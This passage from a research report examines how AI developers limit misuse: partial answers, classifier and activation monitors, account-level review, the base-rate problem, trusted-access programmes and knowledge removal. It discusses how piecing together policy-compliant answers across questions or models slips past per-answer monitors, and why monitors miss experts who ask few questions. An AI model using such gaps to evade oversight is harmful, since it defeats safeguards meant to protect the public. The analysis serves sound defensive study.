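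The main difficulty is the size of the trial needed. Suppose the true success rates for growing cells were the ones Active Site observed, 55% with search and 69% with full answers, and that limited answers fell halfway between. A trial would need more than 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the leakage. Showing that leakage is negligible could take even more, because researchers would have to decide beforehand on the largest difference they would tolerate and then rule out anything larger, not just fail to find a difference.

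Written tests are much cheaper, since each person can answer many questions. Researchers could sensibly start by repeating Zhang and colleagues' trial with a third group that gets only policy-compliant answers. For the strongest closed models, the developer would have to run the trial or cooperate with it, because outsiders cannot switch off the safeguards for the group that gets full answers.

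## Can monitoring and access rules make up for what single answers leak?

Developers who favour partial answers combine them with other safeguards. In June 2025, OpenAI presented high-level answers as one layer of protection alongside automated detection, human review, account suspensions and special access for vetted institutions. These other layers are also a natural reply to the argument that harmless answers add up. A rule about single replies can't limit what a person learns in total, but the company running the model can look for patterns across many of that person's questions.

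### The layers around an answer

The layer closest to the model checks content. OpenAI describes a two-stage misuse monitor for GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns a sensitive subject. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the reply to a risk category and blocks it if the risk is high. For some uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that tracks Astra's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. If this classifier detects signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply until it has been checked separately.

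These tools catch policy violations well but do much less to reduce leakage, because a partial answer that follows the policy should pass all of them.

The next layer is account-level monitoring. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. Signs of malicious intent and a pattern of requests escalating towards harm both count against the account. In biology, OpenAI gives the example of repeated attempts to get actionable help that the policy forbids. Someone piecing together partial answers is harder to recognise, since the policy may permit every request they make.

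OpenAI also uses *safety context*, which combines warning signs from different conversations. It tested this on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message shows what the person intends. This is the closest OpenAI comes to testing for accumulation, but noticing that someone is becoming angry or desperate differs from noticing that a series of technical questions belongs to one project. For cybersecurity, OpenAI says it has widened the context its monitors can see for high-risk users.

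Astra's rules can also change with the user. For users it has flagged as potentially high risk, OpenAI can switch on a stricter *refusal boundary*, like the stricter biology policy it trained Astra to follow. In cybersecurity, the stricter boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. This is a sensible way to limit what a flagged user can accumulate across answers without restricting everyone else, but it can't take back answers the user already has, so its value depends on how early OpenAI flags the user.

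### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a *constitution*, a written set of rules for which content to allow or block. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38% on 5,000 ordinary conversations, but it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that needs less compute. A simple classifier first checks the model's activations and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more thorough classifier, which reads the question and the reply together.

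OpenAI and Anthropic have thus built fairly similar detectors, but they handle suspicious requests differently. OpenAI mainly limits what Astra may say, whereas Anthropic, at Fable 5's launch, passed such requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that it would do this with most biology and chemistry requests. All the classifiers together, including those for cybersecurity, affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

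Anthropic made the biology classifier this broad because harmless and harmful work can look alike. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by August was Claude Opus 5.

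Unlike removing detail, switching to a weaker model doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular overview is too revealing. The reply can leak only what the weaker model knows. But this protects less when the weaker model is also very capable, and Opus 5 was a stronger fallback than Opus 4.8.

### Would an attacker need weeks or months?

Account-level monitoring is useful only if there is time to notice a pattern. *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's July 2025 safety report on a product that browses the web and runs code, estimates that someone would have to question the model persistently over "weeks or months" to cause biological harm with it. OpenAI also claims that if its filters missed harmful help from the model, the company would detect the misuse and respond before severe harm occurred.

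Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a commentary for the non-profit NTI, connects the two claims by saying that a long project makes detection and intervention feasible. Teran says OpenAI's research "shows" that weaponisation would take this long. That is too strong, because the estimate comes from threat modelling and nobody measured how long the work took. OpenAI and outside specialists worked through how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and where AI could help. In September 2026, OpenAI more carefully said it *hypothesises* that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and gave this as the reason it worries less about one reply getting past one layer.

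Laboratory trials support part of the claim. Very few novices in Active Site's trial completed the central tasks in eight weeks, so a novice working on a real weapon would probably need help many times.

But someone can carry out a long project without asking many revealing questions. OpenAI's threat model includes experts, who might get the one thing they are missing from a single overview, and a monitor can't find a pattern in one question. Account-level monitoring is therefore least likely to catch the people whom partial answers probably help most.

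The period may also get shorter, because newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held up Active Site's participants. People who get good advice the first time have less reason to come back. OpenAI said in 2025 that its analysis was sensitive to assumptions about attackers and technology, which it would revisit as conditions changed.

None of this reasoning applies to cybersecurity, where Astra has found unknown flaws and built a working exploit within hours. A review that takes several days might interrupt a biological weapons project in time, but it would be too slow to stop such an attack, so cyber monitoring has to work while the model is running.

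Critics have also questioned whether detection leads to an effective response. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a July 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that ChatGPT Agent was the first system OpenAI had called safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities, and doubts that banning users is effective. Teran is much more favourable overall but asks how quickly OpenAI can detect and stop a malicious user. OpenAI could answer this by having testers carry out long, realistic projects from ordinary accounts, then publishing how many the monitors caught and how long it took.

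### How much does an account's history reveal?

Brown and colleagues showed that a weak model can combine a stronger model's answers, and they also tested whether a monitor could spot users doing this. Their monitor scores each of a user's questions for suspicion and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious. A language model then reads those questions together and judges whether the user is malicious. The simulated users each asked between 10 and 400 questions.

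The researchers report results as an *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen malicious user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Model used as the monitor | AUC from single questions | AUC from account history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small safety classifier | 0.76 | 0.79 |
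| Llama-3-70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

When the larger model, Llama-3-70B, judged single questions, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious in 29% of pairs. With each account's history, it ranked the wrong user as more suspicious in 14%. The small classifier hardly improved with history, perhaps because connecting separate questions takes more general ability. If so, today's models should do better still, since both of these are old.

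The test was made harder by drawing even the honest users' questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, since a weapons project is more difficult to tell from other sensitive science than from recipes and homework. It was made easier because the small classifier, which selected the questions that went into the history, had been trained on examples of the same kind of misuse. Brown and colleagues also found conditions in which false alarms rose sharply for every monitor they tried.

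### Ten attackers in a million accounts

A monitor's usefulness depends on how common malicious users are, which its AUC does not reflect. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 10 of which belong to people planning serious harm, and a monitor flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones. It would flag 9 of the 10 malicious users and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

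This is called the *base-rate problem*, and it affects any search for something rare. Because of it, results from a test set can look much better than results in ordinary use. For example, about 65% of flags were correct in OpenAI's deliberately difficult test of its biology monitor, but that percentage would not hold in a population where almost everyone is harmless.

The monitor in this example is also far better than the ones Brown and colleagues tested. If the suspicion scores of honest and malicious users follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 that wrongly flags 1% of honest users would catch only about 21% of malicious ones, or about two of the ten. To catch 90%, it would have to flag about 40% of honest users. Catching 90% while flagging only 1% of honest users would require an AUC of about 0.995.

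Further checks can make the numbers manageable. The table assumes that each check has the same error rates as the original monitor and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| | Attackers still flagged | Honest users still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| After one check | 9 | 10,000 |
| After two | 8 | 100 |
| After three | 7 | 1 |

The estimate that two checks would leave about 100 accounts, which a human team could easily review, assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. But every check uses the same conversations, so a virologist flagged by one automated classifier will probably be flagged by the next too, and more than 100 honest users would remain.

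A company's response to a flag should therefore depend on how reliable the flag is. Banning 10,000 honest people to stop nine attackers would be indefensible. Setting a stricter refusal boundary for the same 10,000 people is much easier to justify, since most of them would lose only some answers on sensitive subjects. OpenAI's responses range from closer monitoring and stricter blocking to suspensions and bans in higher-concern cases. It admits that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may catch valuable defensive work.

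One of those responses is to invite the user to apply for trusted access, which can make monitoring more accurate and more tolerable. Many of the false alarms will come from professionals whose work involves dangerous subjects. If 9,000 of the 10,000 verified their identities, the company would have about 1,000 unexplained flags to examine to find the same nine attackers.

### Long records and blind spots

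Monitoring can detect patterns across conversations only if those conversations are stored. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, even for business customers. Anthropic says this lets it look for patterns of misuse, and the launch announcement mentions attacks spread across many requests. The company promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

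Companies that handle medical, legal or financial records have good reasons to dislike such a rule. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data retention policy* reports that the rule put off some business customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic offered them an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps Claude logs in the customer's cloud storage. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer receives the alerts and nobody at Anthropic reads them.

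That arrangement protects privacy and could improve some judgements, because a hospital knows which of its staff work on pathogens. It also requires the customer to employ people who can recognise a biological or cyber threat and act on it. Ordinary users have no such arrangement, and closer monitoring intrudes more on their privacy. A person researching an illness or a political subject may ask less freely if a company keeps and analyses months of their questions.

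Even a complete record covers only one company's users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* says people running malicious campaigns may use different AI models at different stages. An earlier edition (2025) describes an influence operation that OpenAI and Anthropic had disrupted separately. OpenAI made the connection only after Anthropic published its findings. Faster sharing between companies would help, but it would also spread sensitive information about users, most of whom would be innocent if the flags were as unreliable as those in the example.

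### Who gets trusted access?

Monitoring is meant to infer a person's intentions from their questions, while trusted access uses evidence from outside the conversation. Using pathogen biology as an example, Wybitul proposes refusing uncertain requests by default and letting people unlock categories of knowledge by proving who they are.

| Risk | Example | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
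| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

An identity check would cost less than two dollars per user, leave a record for investigators, and deter some people from misusing the model. A certificate is harder to get and is better evidence of whether someone can handle dangerous knowledge responsibly.

Wybitul's high-risk category includes questions about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Such questions are conceptual, and OpenAI's policy would probably allow general answers to them. Wybitul wants to restrict them because people can combine the answers. OpenAI's trusted access instead mostly gives vetted users detail that the public does not get. That reduces the harm restrictions do to researchers, but does not by itself reduce what leaks from partial answers still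 open to everyone. To directly limit what people can combine, a developer would also have to require verification for some of those answers.

Wybitul argues that requiring verification would cause little disruption. Even if the requirement covered every question about pathogens, it would affect only about 0.85% of queries, according to an estimate based on Claude usage data. But that is an average over all queries, and the burden would fall unevenly. A microbiology student might run into the rule every day and, unlike a professional, may have no certificate to show.

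The programmes that exist are narrower than Wybitul's proposal.

| Programme | Who can take part | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted life-science organisations | Higher-risk dual-use answers |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) | Organisations, and individuals who verify their identity | More help with authorised defence |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals | Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research |
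| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security professionals | Looser cyber safeguards on some models |

For biology, OpenAI checks the institution, reviews the intended use and continues to monitor what its members do. For cybersecurity, individuals can apply, but they must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue. OpenAI is expanding access in phases and restricting high-risk organisations and countries. Neither programme allows the most dangerous kinds of help.

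Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, says Mythos 5.1, Fable's restricted twin, was at first open only to a set of US organisations, and that the company planned to add more American and international partners. Anthropic developed the life-science programme with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that other biology and chemistry researchers would "for now" have to use the company's less capable Opus models.

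These access rules favour established institutions in rich countries. An independent biologist may have no organisation to apply through, and a university in a poorer country may have no certificate that an American company recognises. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such people, which is fair but slow. The exclusion also weakens cyber defence, because small organisations and volunteer software maintainers have flaws to fix but may be the last to get good tools.

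A more basic limit is that verification establishes who someone is, not what they will do. Some qualified people have bad intentions, and criminals steal accounts. OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity includes stolen accounts and work outside an approved purpose, so it keeps monitoring vetted users. Vetted users also get more dangerous help than the public does, so one vetting mistake may matter more than many overviews that leak hazardous information.

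### Removing the knowledge

A developer can avoid some of these problems by making sure the model never learns the dangerous material. A model can't reveal a fact it never learned, however many questions someone asks, so nobody has to keep a record of the questions. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for the most dangerous biological subjects.

How well removal works probably depends on the subject. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which a developer would want to keep, so a model trained without any cyberattack material might still work out how to attack a system. Removal may work better for subjects that rely more on specific facts, such as the properties of a rare pathogen.

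*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. Wybitul cites research showing that capabilities are hard to define, hard to trace to particular data and hard to remove without damaging others. Many methods hide knowledge instead of deleting it.

Either method also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers and network defenders. A developer could train a separate model for vetted users, but maintaining one for every combination of permissions would be impractical. Wybitul suggests storing each sensitive subject in its own part of a single model and running that part only for people with permission. So far this is only an idea, and it is doubtful that developers can separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology so cleanly.

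Removing hazardous training data matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifiers, reviewers or identity checks, so the missing data is one of the few protections that remain. That protection may not last, because later training can restore some of the missing ability, as it did for the biological model Evo 2.
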